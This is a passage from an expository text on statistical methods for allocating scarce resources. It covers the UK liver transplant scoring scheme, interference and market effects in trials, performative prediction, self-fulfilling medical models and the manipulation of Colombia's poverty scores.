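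A longer horizon could reverse the order, but it might have to be much longer. The following table starts from the Edinburgh medians and adds invented survival rates for the years after the fifth. It assumes that deaths are spread evenly within each five-year period. It also assumes that without a transplant, younger patients would live an average of another 0.4 years between years 5 and 10 and 0.1 years between years 10 and 15, while older patients would not live past year 5.

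| Horizon | Older recipients still alive | Younger recipients still alive | Gain per older patient | Gain per younger patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 85% | 85% | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 years | 60% | 78% | 7.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 15 years | 30% | 70% | 9.5 years | 9.2 years |
| 20 years | 10% | 60% | 10.5 years | 12.5 years |

With these numbers, older patients still rank first if the horizon is doubled or even tripled, and younger patients overtake them only at longer horizons. When the horizon is short, a benefit score ranks patients by need, because nearly everyone who gets a liver survives most of that period and patients differ mainly in how soon they would die without one. The ranking follows utility when the horizon is very long, because the time people would live without a transplant is then a small part of the total. The developers chose five years for lack of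 data, but in doing so they also decided how much life after the transplant should count.

A longer horizon has drawbacks too. Twenty-year survival is known only for people who had their transplants at least twenty years ago, when treatment was different. The score would also depend much more on the second model. The British Liver Trust says that doctors find it hard to predict how long someone will live after a transplant, although *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* gives a more confident assessment. Better data would not settle whether forty extra years for one person should take priority over ten for another who is closer to death.

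### Learning how long people live without a transplant

Because the ranking depends so heavily on predicted survival without a transplant, errors in that prediction matter most. Survival without a transplant is also harder to learn from records than survival after one, because most people on the list get a transplant. Among 1,029 people who joined in 2014–15, 51% had a transplant within six months and 74% within two years. Only 5% were still waiting after two years, so there is little direct evidence about how long people survive without a transplant in years three to five.

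Statisticians call a record censored when it ends before the outcome occurs. A patient who gets a liver after four months would have lived at least four months without it, but nobody knows how much longer. Standard survival models use the four months and assume the patient would then have faced the same risk as similar patients who stayed on the list. This is a form of the no-unmeasured-confounding assumption, and it fails if doctors choose the sickest patients using information that isn't in the model.

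Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 are severely ill and 100 are stable. Without a transplant, a severely ill patient has a 40% chance of dying in each six-month period, and a stable patient has a 10% chance. In the first six months, 40 severely ill and 10 stable patients die, leaving 60 and 90. Surgeons then give livers to 50 of the severely ill. Of the 100 people still on the list, 4 severely ill and 9 stable patients die in the next six months, or 13%. If nobody had received a liver, 24 and 9 of the 150 would have died, or 22%. A model that treats the transplants as random will estimate that 0.75 × 0.87 = 65% of patients survive a year without a transplant, but the true figure is 58.5%.

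If the records show who is severely ill, analysts can correct the error by weighting, as in the 200-household city. The 10 severely ill patients still on the list then represent all 60, and the estimated death rate rises from 13% to the true 22%. Weighting requires recent information about each patient's condition. Since 2018, centres have had to submit new data on every adult patient at least every three months, which should help future versions of the model.

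The error changes the ranking when it is larger for some patients than for others. For example, if surgeons used to act faster when a younger patient got worse, the records would make younger patients look better able to wait than they are. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in waiting-list data may make the predictions less accurate, but we can't tell from their results how much of the 598-day gap such biases explain. Some of the gap is probably real, since older people with the same blood test results may well die sooner.

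### The cancer patients

Attia, Rowe and colleagues, in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*, 2023), criticised an implausible prediction that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than a patient without cancer whose record was otherwise identical. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and cancer patients rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years.

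Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the problem came from using separate models for the two groups. The model of survival without a transplant for cancer patients was based on 660 people, and the one for everyone else on 3,859. Patients who join the list because of a tumour may have livers that otherwise work fairly well. If so, the cancer model could be roughly right for a typical cancer patient but too optimistic for someone with both a tumour and a failing liver, because the data included few such people. Neither model looks odd by itself, so somebody would notice the problem only by running the same patient through both. The study of survival benefit mentioned above avoids this by using a single model for patients with and without cancer.

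*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), a letter by four transplant specialists, defended the scheme. According to a reader's summary posted below the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the specialists argued that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed out that fewer people on the list were dying. These are reasons to give some cancer patients a lower score, but they do not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen predicted survival without a transplant.

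Prasad also wrote that transplantation is a zero-sum game, in which any change to the allocation helps one patient by harming another. This is true of who gets each liver, but a change in the rule can also change the total benefit. In the planners' simulation, the same donors yielded 4,581 patient-years under one rule and 5,262 under another.

NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models in October 2022 to correct the problem. In *NLOS Review* (2025), PSC Support (a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts) and six other patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

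### Results since 2018

Allen and colleagues report that in the scheme's first two years, significantly fewer people died on the waiting list than before, people survived significantly longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not worsen. These are successes, and the scheme was designed to achieve the first two.

It is less clear that the improvement came from ranking patients by benefit. The scheme also replaced regional offers with national ones, so very sick patients could now receive livers from other regions, and it introduced a more detailed prediction of need. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that these two changes explain the improvement. The planners' simulation fits that view, since ranking by need and ranking by benefit prevented the same number of deaths.

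Later results in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which follows patients up to September 2025, are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of people died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Outcomes since 2018 have therefore ranged from much better than before to no better, though the pandemic disrupted transplants during this period. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. In May 2023, after discussions in the monitoring committee, NHS Blood and TransplantAdjusted the model to stop counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, even though this had been a statistically significant predictor.

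The scheme's effects on age groups depend on the outcome measured. The Edinburgh researchers note that after the scheme began, allocation shifted from younger to older patients and death rates became equal across ages. Judged by death rates, the scheme corrected an imbalance, but the gap in waiting times between younger and older patients widened. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, drawing on a BBC report, says that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. It puts the present gap at 156 days in one place and over 200 in another.

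The score measures only survival, so it leaves out how terrible a long wait can be for someone who survives it. PSC Support and the other groups collected accounts from patients who had waited for years. One could do little but sleep on the sofa by the second year, and another had made a plan to end their life. A patient who would survive five years in that state without a transplant has almost nothing to gain from one, according to the score. The groups therefore asked for quality of life to count, though they accepted that it is hard to compare between diseases.

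Doctors still have some room to help such patients, because centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts stopped before death. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, about 2,400 of the roughly 6,600 transplants from deceased donors went to named patients ranked by the score. The rest went through other routes, including separate lists for emergencies and rare conditions.

### The 2025 review

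NHS Blood and Transplant had the scheme reviewed in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* quotes several recommendations from a September draft. The draft proposed replacing the benefit score with one based on need, which would include quality of life and other clinical factors as well as the usual blood tests. The new scheme would not use age as an unadjusted variable, and it would have a simpler design, an appeals process, and a tool people could use to calculate a patient's score. PSC Support welcomed these proposals but complained that some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had not been made.

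Manas (2025) announced in the December *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that implementation would begin under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe had co-written the letter about cancer patients. A month earlier, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still working out what the recommendations would do, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect that October, kept the benefit score, which includes age among its 16 patient characteristics.

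For younger patients, the recommendation on age probably matters more than the switch from benefit to need. The current score already follows need closely, so if a need-based score used the same predictions of survival without a transplant, the older Edinburgh group would still come first, with a predicted 263 days against 861 for the younger group. Leaving age out would make the rankings of equally ill patients of different ages more equal. If older patients do die sooner at the same level of illness, more of them would then die waiting. If the predicted difference comes mostly from censored records, the scheme would lose little by ignoring it. To find out which is true, the statisticians need better estimates of how long people of each age live without a transplant, and the scheme's own three-monthly records are the obvious source.

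## When one person's outcome depends on what others receive

A patient who misses one liver may well get a later one. The UK score leaves this out because it compares receiving the offered liver with never receiving a transplant. How soon the patient is offered another suitable liver depends on who else is still waiting, and therefore on who got the last one. Statisticians use the term "interference" when one person's outcome depends on what other people receive.

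With interference, the potential outcome Y_i(k) has to become Y_i(a), where a is the whole allocation and not just person i's own option. Suppose a village has 100 people and ten grants. There are

100! / (10! × 90!) = 17,310,309,456,440

ways to hand out the grants, so each person has about 17 trillion potential outcomes instead of two. Even the effect of a grant on one woman is no longer a single number. She gets a grant in 1.7 trillion of these allocations and goes without in the other 15.6 trillion, and her outcome could be different in each.

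### Assumptions that make the problem manageable

Nobody can estimate that many outcomes, so researchers assume that a person's outcome depends only on her own grant and on some summary of what the others get. The rule that produces this summary is called an exposure mapping. If e_i(a) is the summary for person i, the assumption is

Y_i(a) = Y_i(a_i, e_i(a)),

where a_i is what person i herself receives. If the 100 villagers live in groups of five, some common assumptions have these consequences:

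| What a person's outcome depends on | Potential outcomes per person |
|---|---|
| The whole allocation | About 17 trillion |
| Her own grant and which of the four others in her group have one | 32 |
| Her own grant and how many of the four others have one | 10 |
| Her own grant and the total number of grants, which is always ten | 2 |
| Her own grant only (no interference) | 2 |

Interference only within groups is a natural assumption for school classes, or for remote villages that trade little with each other. When people's contacts don't fall into neat groups, researchers can use a network and let each person's outcome depend on what her contacts receive.

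If only the total number of grants matters, each person again has just two potential outcomes, because every allocation the village can choose has ten grants. Interference could then be strong without affecting who should get the grants. It would still matter if the village were deciding between ten grants and fifty, or if its forecasts came from a trial that gave grants to half the population.

### Jobs gained and jobs taken

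In the earlier training example, 60% of those who drew a place had a job a year later, against 40% of the others. Suppose these rates hold in a town with 100 job seekers, half of them trained, but the town has exactly 50 vacancies and trained applicants only take jobs that untrained ones would have had. Fifty people would find work with or without the course. The 20-point gap arises because the course raises the employment rate of the trained by 10 points and lowers that of the untrained by 10. If the office trained everyone, employment would stay at 50%.

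*A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* shows that a market passes on some of a programme's effect to people outside the programme, so their outcomes no longer indicate what would have happened without it.

To measure such losses, a researcher needs some towns where nobody gets help. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, arranged this for a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They randomly set the share of job seekers to be helped in each of 235 local labour markets, at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, then randomly chose that share of the eligible people in each market. This let them compare people who were not chosen in areas with the programme to similar people in areas without it. In the example, that comparison would be 40% against 50%, showing that the untrained lost 10 points.

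After eight months, the people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely than the others to have found a stable job. But Crépon and colleagues found that these gains did not last, and that they came partly from displacing eligible job seekers who got no help. This displacement was greatest in weak labour markets and where educated job seekers competed mainly with each other. Overall, the programme had very little net benefit.

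An employment service that relied on ordinary trials could easily send its advisers to the wrong areas. When people who get help take jobs from people who don't, the employment gap between the two groups widens, so the programme looks most effective in the areas where it most harms the people left out.

### Effects that run through prices

In a large market, one person's outcome can depend on what everyone else receives, because allocations affect prices. Munro, Kuang and Wager (2025), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, simplify the problem by assuming that what others receive affects a person only through prices. Person i's outcome is then Y_i(a) = Y_i(a_i, p(a)), where a_i is what person i receives and p(a) is the set of prices that results from allocation a.

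Their main example is a cash programme for poor families in the Philippines. Filmer and colleagues had tested it by randomly choosing which villages took part. Children in eligible families were healthier in villages with the programme than in villages without it, but children in ineligible families were less healthy. Families that received cash bought more eggs, remote villages could not easily supply more, and the price rose. Ineligible children then ate less protein.

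Munro and colleagues split the effect of helping one person into a direct effect on that person and an indirect effect on everybody else. For a single good, the indirect effect of helping someone of kind x is

−(r / s) × D(x),

where D(x) is how much more of the good that person buys because of the help, s is how much the average person's demand, minus supply, changes when the price rises by one unit, and r is how much the average outcome changes.

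Suppose a village has 100 households with one child each, and giving cash to one household leads it to buy two more eggs a week. If each one-peso rise in price narrows the gap between demand and supply by half an egg per household, or 50 eggs in all, the price has to rise by 0.04 pesos to offset the two extra eggs. If each additional peso lowers a child's health score by 0.1, each child loses 0.004 and all 100 together lose 0.4. The formula gives the same result: −(−0.1 / −0.5) × 2 = −0.4. In a village of 1,000 households, the price would rise only a tenth as much, but ten times as many children would be affected, so the total loss would be the same.

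These effects on others can change who should get the money. Suppose cash would raise one family's health score by 1.0 and lead it to buy two more eggs, and would raise another's by 1.2 and lead it to buy five more. The first family's purchases would lower scores elsewhere in the village by a total of 0.4, and the second's by 1.0. The net gains are therefore 0.6 and 0.2, so the first family should come first even though the second benefits more from the cash.

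An ordinary randomised trial within one market can measure the direct effect on each kind of person and how much more they buy. It can't measure how people respond to prices, because everyone faces the same ones. Munro and colleagues propose adding small random discounts and fees, of perhaps 1% or 2% of the price. They also describe a more cautious approach that doesn't need these discounts and fees, which is to look for the best rule that leaves prices where they were during the trial. With one good, such a rule helps people whose direct gain is more than a fixed multiple of their additional demand. The multiple is chosen to keep total demand unchanged.

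*Policy Targeting with Market Equilibrium* (2026) uses the same channel to study which groups of consumers should get coupons. It assumes everyone in a group has the same tastes and income. Munro and colleagues let individuals differ freely, which seems safer for an agency that wants to know who would benefit.

### Competing for good schools

Admission cutoffs can make one person's outcome depend on what others receive, much as prices do. In Chile, a central system assigns most children to schools using each family's ranked list. A child gets into a popular school if she is above its cutoff, which depends on what all the other families want.

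Munro (2025), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, estimates what happens when the government tells families about school quality. The rules for assigning school places are known, so he doesn't need to guess how families' choices affect each other. He can estimate how the information changes the lists of schools they submit, then use the rules to work out the new assignments.

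If one ignores competition between families, the information seems to raise low-income families' access to good schools by nearly 1.5 percentage points. When Munro accounts for that competition, informing everyone raises access by only 0.5 points, because many good schools are full. Informing only selected families would raise access by 1.8 points, more than three times as much, presumably because fewer well-informed families would then compete for the same places.

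These figures are less reliable than results from an experiment. Families reported whether they had received the information, and those who remembered it may already have cared more about schools. Munro also assumes that families who received the information didn't share it with their friends. A government might reasonably refuse to keep parents uninformed, no matter how good the results.

### Cash that helped the neighbours

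Interference can also benefit people who receive nothing. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, looked for such effects in GiveDirectly's Kenyan experiment, described earlier. More than 10,500 households received money. During the 12 months when payments peaked, they equaled about 16% of the participating villages' annual economic output.

The researchers randomised at two levels here too. They divided the 653 villages into 68 groups of neighbouring villages. In 33 groups, two-thirds of the villages received payments, and in the other 35, one-third did. Households and businesses therefore differed by chance in how much money arrived nearby.

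About a year and a half after the payments began, recipient households were spending $339 more per year than they would have without the programme, and non-recipient households $335 more (both adjusted for local prices), a rise of about 13% for each group. Recipients had probably gained more in the first few months, before most of the interviews. Most of the non-recipients' additional income came from wages, as recipients spent their money locally and businesses paid more to workers. Non-recipients were not running down their savings or living on gifts from neighbours.

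Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even at the peak of the transfers. Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had spare capacity, since the average non-farm business served about two customers an hour. The Philippine villages could not easily produce more eggs, and prices of protein-rich foods there rose by 5% to 7%. Whether neighbours gain or lose therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether supply can grow. Outside donors paid for the Kenyan programme, which probably also helped. If the government had taxed the same villages to fund it, non-recipients might not have gained.

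The effects also crossed village borders. Business revenue rose by $322 per household in villages with payments and by $237 in villages without them. A direct comparison of the two kinds of village gave a difference of −$30, with a wide margin of error, so a researcher who assumed that effects stopped at the border would have concluded that the money had no effect on businesses.

GiveDirectly paid every eligible household in the chosen villages, so we can't tell from the data how much of such a household's gain came from its own money and how much from its neighbours'. The earlier estimates of which households gained most have the same limitation. This matters to an allocator because recipients might gain a different amount if the charity paid only half of the eligible households in each village.

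### Rearranging a fixed group of people

Sometimes the scarce resource is other people. A school cannot give all its weaker pupils more strong classmates, because a strong pupil who joins one class has to leave another. A reallocation effect is the change in the average outcome when the total supply stays fixed and only the matching changes. Graham, Imbens and Ridder developed methods for estimating these effects.

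Reallocation can fail to help even if everyone benefits from strong classmates. Suppose two classes have 30 pupils each, and a school swaps three strong pupils from class B for three pupils from class A who are not strong. The share of strong pupils rises by 10 percentage points in A and falls by 10 in B. If all pupils respond equally to that share, the gains and losses cancel out. The swap raises the average outcome only if the pupils in A respond more than those in B. So the school needs to know how the effect differs between pupils, which is harder to estimate than the average effect.

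In *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013) used estimates of how people affect each other to sort them into groups at the US Air Force Academy, then tested the result in an experiment. They believed their study was the first to do this.

#### What they estimated

The academy assigns first-year students at random to squadrons of about 30, who live, eat and study together. Chance made some squadrons stronger than others, so confounding was not a problem. Carrell and colleagues used the records of about 7,000 students from six graduating classes and divided the students into thirds by the grades predicted from their entry records.

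The weakest third of students earned higher grades when more of their squadron had scored in the top quarter on the verbal section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. A 10-percentage-point increase in that share raised their grade average by about 0.046, on a scale where the typical student had 2.8. For the other two-thirds, the estimated effects were not clearly different from zero. It therefore looked possible to help the weakest students, without hurting the middle third, by moving high verbal scorers from the middle third's squadrons into theirs.

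#### What they built

The academy's leaders wanted fewer students on academic probation. In the next two incoming classes, about 2,700 students, the researchers randomly chose half to be placed in squadrons at random, as usual, and used a computer program to sort the other half. The program made the lowest share of high verbal scorers among any weak student's squadron peers as high as possible, while keeping squadrons equal in size and similar in their numbers of women, athletes and minority students.

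The program produced two kinds of squadron. One combined many weak students with many high verbal scorers, and the other consisted mostly of middling students. The predicted and actual effects on grades were:

| Students | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Strongest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |
| All | +0.015 | +0.001 |

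The students the academy wanted to help did worse than they would have under random assignment. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the weakest students did worse in only 39 of 1,000 simulations that assumed the researchers' model was right. The old pattern had not disappeared either. Weak students in the new random squadrons still seemed to do better with more high verbal scorers around them, though this estimate was imprecise.

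#### Where the forecast went beyond the data

By the measure they used, the researchers had hardly extrapolated. In the past, high verbal scorers had made up 28% of a weak student's squadron on average and 50% at most. In the sorted squadrons, they made up 38% on average and 41% at most. But the new squadrons also had many more weak students and far fewer middling ones, a combination that had been rare. A few earlier squadrons had come close to it by chance, and weak students in them had done no worse than others.

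The model used the make-up of the whole squadron, but students study with only a few of its members. A survey that about a quarter of the students answered suggests that the share of weak students among a weak student's study partners was 17 percentage points higher in the sorted squadrons than in the random ones. The share of high verbal scorers among those partners rose by 6 points, which could be due to chance, while picking partners at random would have raised it by 10. Among friends, it hardly rose at all. Roommate records, which don't depend on the survey, also show that weak students in sorted squadrons chose strong roommates less often than the numbers available would explain.

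Carrell and colleagues conclude that the students had separated into groups of similar ability, and that this probably reversed the effect. That is plausible, but much of the harm may have come from the sorting rule itself, which did not limit the number of weak students in a squadron. The share of study partners who were weak rose by 17 points. Random choice would have produced 12.5 of those points, because the computer had put so many weak students together, and only 4.6 came from students' preference for people like themselves. The researchers also could not rule out that weak students need students of middle ability around them to benefit from the strongest.

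The researchers would have liked to recommend a method that avoids such failures, but wrote, "Regrettably, we do not now see such a methodology." They chose extreme sorting to make any effect easier to detect, but a cautious academy could at least have tried milder sorting first.

### When interference can be ignored

Interference is safe to ignore when helping one person could not plausibly affect another. This is probably true of the reminders to New York students, as long as there is enough financial aid for everyone who applies, but not of a course that prepares people for a fixed number of vacancies, since each person hired leaves one fewer vacancy for everyone else.

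An allocator can also ignore interference that is the same under every allocation being compared. In the St. Louis study, the number of places in each service each week did not depend on which households filled them. Rehoused households may make it harder for each other to find flats. If that difficulty depends only on how many households are rehoused, the recorded outcomes already include it, and it would not change with the allocation. But if large families compete for a few large flats, an allocation that sends more of them to rehousing could do worse than forecast.

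A small programme leaves each outsider's outcome almost unchanged, so forecasts for the recipients may be accurate. But tiny losses to many outsiders can add up to a large part of the gain, as the egg example shows.

A small trial can also give the wrong forecast for a large programme. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) gives the example of a road toll. If a city raises the toll for a few randomly chosen drivers, some will stay at home and the roads will be as crowded as before. If it raises the toll for everyone, traffic will fall, and some drivers will return because the roads are emptier. The trial therefore overstates how many drivers the toll would keep off the road.

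## Whether a forecast survives the rule that is built on it

Every forecast comes from data that people produced under some earlier rule. The St. Louis records, for example, describe households that providers served in order of arrival. When an agency replaces the old rule with one based on forecasts, it can change the conditions that made the forecasts accurate. This can happen in at least five ways:

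- Different people apply. Suppose that a housing place lowers the chance of a return to homelessness from 50% to 20% among the families in the records. The city announces that families now come first, and families who are staying with relatives begin to apply. For them, a place lowers the chance from 20% to 10%. If they make up half of the applicants and the forms don't identify them, the average benefit falls from 30 points to 20.
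- People report different things. An applicant who learns that a vulnerability score of 8 leads to long-term housing has a reason to give answers that add up to 8.
- Staff act differently. They may ignore the recommendations, or trust them so much that they stop looking for problems the form leaves out.
- A service works differently for a new mix of people. Suppose a caseworker in transitional housing has 40 hours a week for 20 households, and severe cases need three hours each while mild cases need one. With ten of each, the time is just enough. If a new rule fills the building with severe cases, each gets two hours, but the forecasts date from when they got three.
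- The agency records different outcomes. If low-priority households in St. Louis learn that asking for help gets them nothing, they may stop asking, and their recorded return rate will fall even if they lose their homes as often as before.

Liu and colleagues therefore treat the introduction of a predictive model as a change of policy, even when staff still make the final decisions.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

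Moving a programme to a new place raises a similar problem. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) separates three claims that people often confuse: that a programme works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial can establish the first, but an agency needs the third.

Her main example is a nutrition programme in rural Tamil Nadu, India, that taught mothers about feeding children and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh then copied the programme. After six years, malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, although carers in the programme areas knew more about nutrition. Families often gave a child the project's food in place of the usual meal,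 which went to someone else. In rural Bangladesh, men also did the shopping, and in many homes a mother-in-law was in charge of the women. So the mothers who attended the lessons often did not decide what their children ate.

Cartwright writes the outcome of person u as

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)·X(u) + W(u),

where X is 1 with the programme and 0 without it, b(u) is the individual effect, and the other terms cover everything else. A trial estimates the average of b among the people in it. But b depends on what Cartwright calls support factors, the other things that have to be in place for the programme to work.

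Suppose the food adds 2 kg to a child's weight if the family gives it on top of normal meals, and nothing otherwise. The average effect in a trial will be 1.6 kg in a region where 80% of families do this, and 0.4 kg in a region where only 20% do. Enrolling more children in the first region would make the 1.6 kg estimate more precise, but no more useful as a forecast for the second region.

If the planners know how common each support factor s is in the new region, they can correct the forecast:

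average effect here = Σ_s P(s here) × (average effect there among people with s).

In the example, this gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4 kg. The correction assumes that people with the same support factors respond the same way in both places, and that the trial included people with every relevant combination of those factors.

*Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) identifies two premises that planners need in addition to the trial result. Cartwright's address adds another, about the effect of the policy itself. The full argument is then:

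1. The programme improved the outcome there.
2. It can play the same causal role here.
3. The support factors it needs are present here, for at least some people.
4. Introducing it will not undo the second or third premise.

Economists call the problem with the fourth premise the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. When a government uses an observed regularity to steer the economy, people may change their behaviour in response, and the regularity can disappear. An agency can therefore face the problem of a new setting in its own city, which may work differently under a new rule.

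In *Evidence, Argument and Prediction* (2013), Cartwright holds that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. A larger trial strengthens only the first premise. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the programme will help somebody here, which is not enough for an allocator to decide who should receive it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

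Ordinary statistics looks for a model that fits a fixed distribution of people and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results when an agency uses model θ. If ℓ measures the size of an error, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ),

which is its average error on data that it helped to create. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit those data better, so that re-estimating it gives the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

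An example with their formulas shows the difference. Suppose there are two equally large groups of job seekers, and each person has a 70% chance of finding work in group A and a 30% chance in group B. An employment office starts showing its forecasts to employers. For every 10 percentage points that a group's forecast is above or below 50%, the share of the group that finds work moves 2 points in the same direction.

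| Forecasts in use | A: forecast | A: actual | B: forecast | B: actual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

If the office keeps re-estimating, its forecast for group A rises from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. The forecasts are then exactly right, but group B's chance of work has fallen from 30% to 25%. The performatively optimal forecasts, which are optimal only in having the smallest average error, are exaggerated. Their error is smaller because they push both groups towards extremes, where outcomes are easier to predict. They are also the worst forecasts for group B. An office that wanted to protect group B would do better not to show employers any forecasts.

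Perdomo and colleagues prove that re-estimation leads to a stable model if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, the forecasts may never settle. A stable model can also be a poor one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which re-estimation ends at a model with the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find forecasts that shape outcomes and still match them so well that no feasible computation can tell the two apart. It also raises the question of whether such forecasts are valuable, and the employment example gives some reason to doubt that they are.

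### A harmful model that looks more accurate

Accuracy can even improve because a model does harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, demonstrate. In their example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose the numbers are these:

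| | Survive with radiotherapy | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |

A model fitted to the hospital's records correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40% for the two groups of patients. The hospital therefore stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and the number of survivors falls from 100 to 80. If it had stopped treating the other group instead, nobody would have died as a result.

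Hospitals often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was working better.

A calibration check, which compares forecasts with actual rates, would reveal the change, because only 20% of patients with a forecast of 40% now survive. But a model that helps patients can also fail this check. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond in time to prevent it, the model's forecasts will seem too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model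 can be calibrated both before and after launch only if it makes no difference to outcomes, though their proof covers a simple case with two groups and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. A hospital that finds a mismatch therefore still has to check whether its patients are doing better or worse.

Re-estimating the model can remove this warning sign. The cancer model would now predict 60% and 20%, both correct, and the hospital would keep withholding treatment from the wrong patients. Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients die without it, and the re-estimated model predicts 0%. If the machine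 later improves, the hospital won't learn that these patients could now benefit. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that such forecasts obstruct learning even when they don't change the outcome. If a patient would have died even with ECMO, the death still seems to confirm the forecast, and doctors cannot tell whether ECMO would have saved the patient.

The pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because the care they had received improved their outcomes. When a model's forecasts determine who gets care, they also affect the outcomes used to train later models, which will then make the same kind of error.

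### Poverty scores in Colombia

People can also change the information that goes into a forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes attempts to change a model's result by altering its inputs as little as possible. In Colombia, the changes affected hundreds of thousands of records.

From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed households about their housing, education, family and income. A computer program turned the answers into a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and later other benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people.

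At first, local politicians seem to have exploited the timing of the interviews. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and interviews surged before the 1997 mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. From 1998, far more people had scores just below the cut-off than just above it, and this gap grew over the following years.

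Camacho and Conover also found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31.

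Household surveys that didn't affect eligibility showed no jump at 47, and the share of interviews in poorer neighbourhoods had hardly changed. This counts against innocent explanations such as an economic downturn or better targeting of poor neighbourhoods. The jump was also larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. In most cases, the recorded answers did produce the recorded score, so somebody must have changed the answers rather than the score, and an audit that only recalculated scores would have missed most of the cheating.

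Suppose that insurance lowers a family's risk of serious medical debt by 15 percentage points if its true score is between 40 and 47, and by 5 if its true score is slightly higher. If manipulation means that a third of the families recorded between 40 and 47 have true scores just above the cut-off, the average benefit in that band is about 12 points, not the forecast 15. Camacho and Conover also warn that comparing people just below a cut-off with those just above it, a popular way of measuring effects, is invalid when people can sort themselves, or be sorted, to one side.

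The growing gap also shows a limit of the theory of performative prediction, which assumes that a model produces the same response each time it is used. In Colombia, the response grew while the formula stayed the same. Keeping the formula secret might have prevented some of this, but people have good reasons to want to know how an agency ranks them. The draft review of the UK liver scheme proposed a tool for that purpose, though a patient's blood test is at least harder to change than an answer on a form.

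### Caseworkers who ignored the forecasts

A rule can also fail because staff don't follow it. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a Swiss trial of a system that, as much of the literature recommends, predicted each job seeker's months of stable employment over the next year under each type of programme. One job seeker's forecasts were 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a course on job search or personal skills. The system updated the forecasts every two weeks and marked the best options in green.

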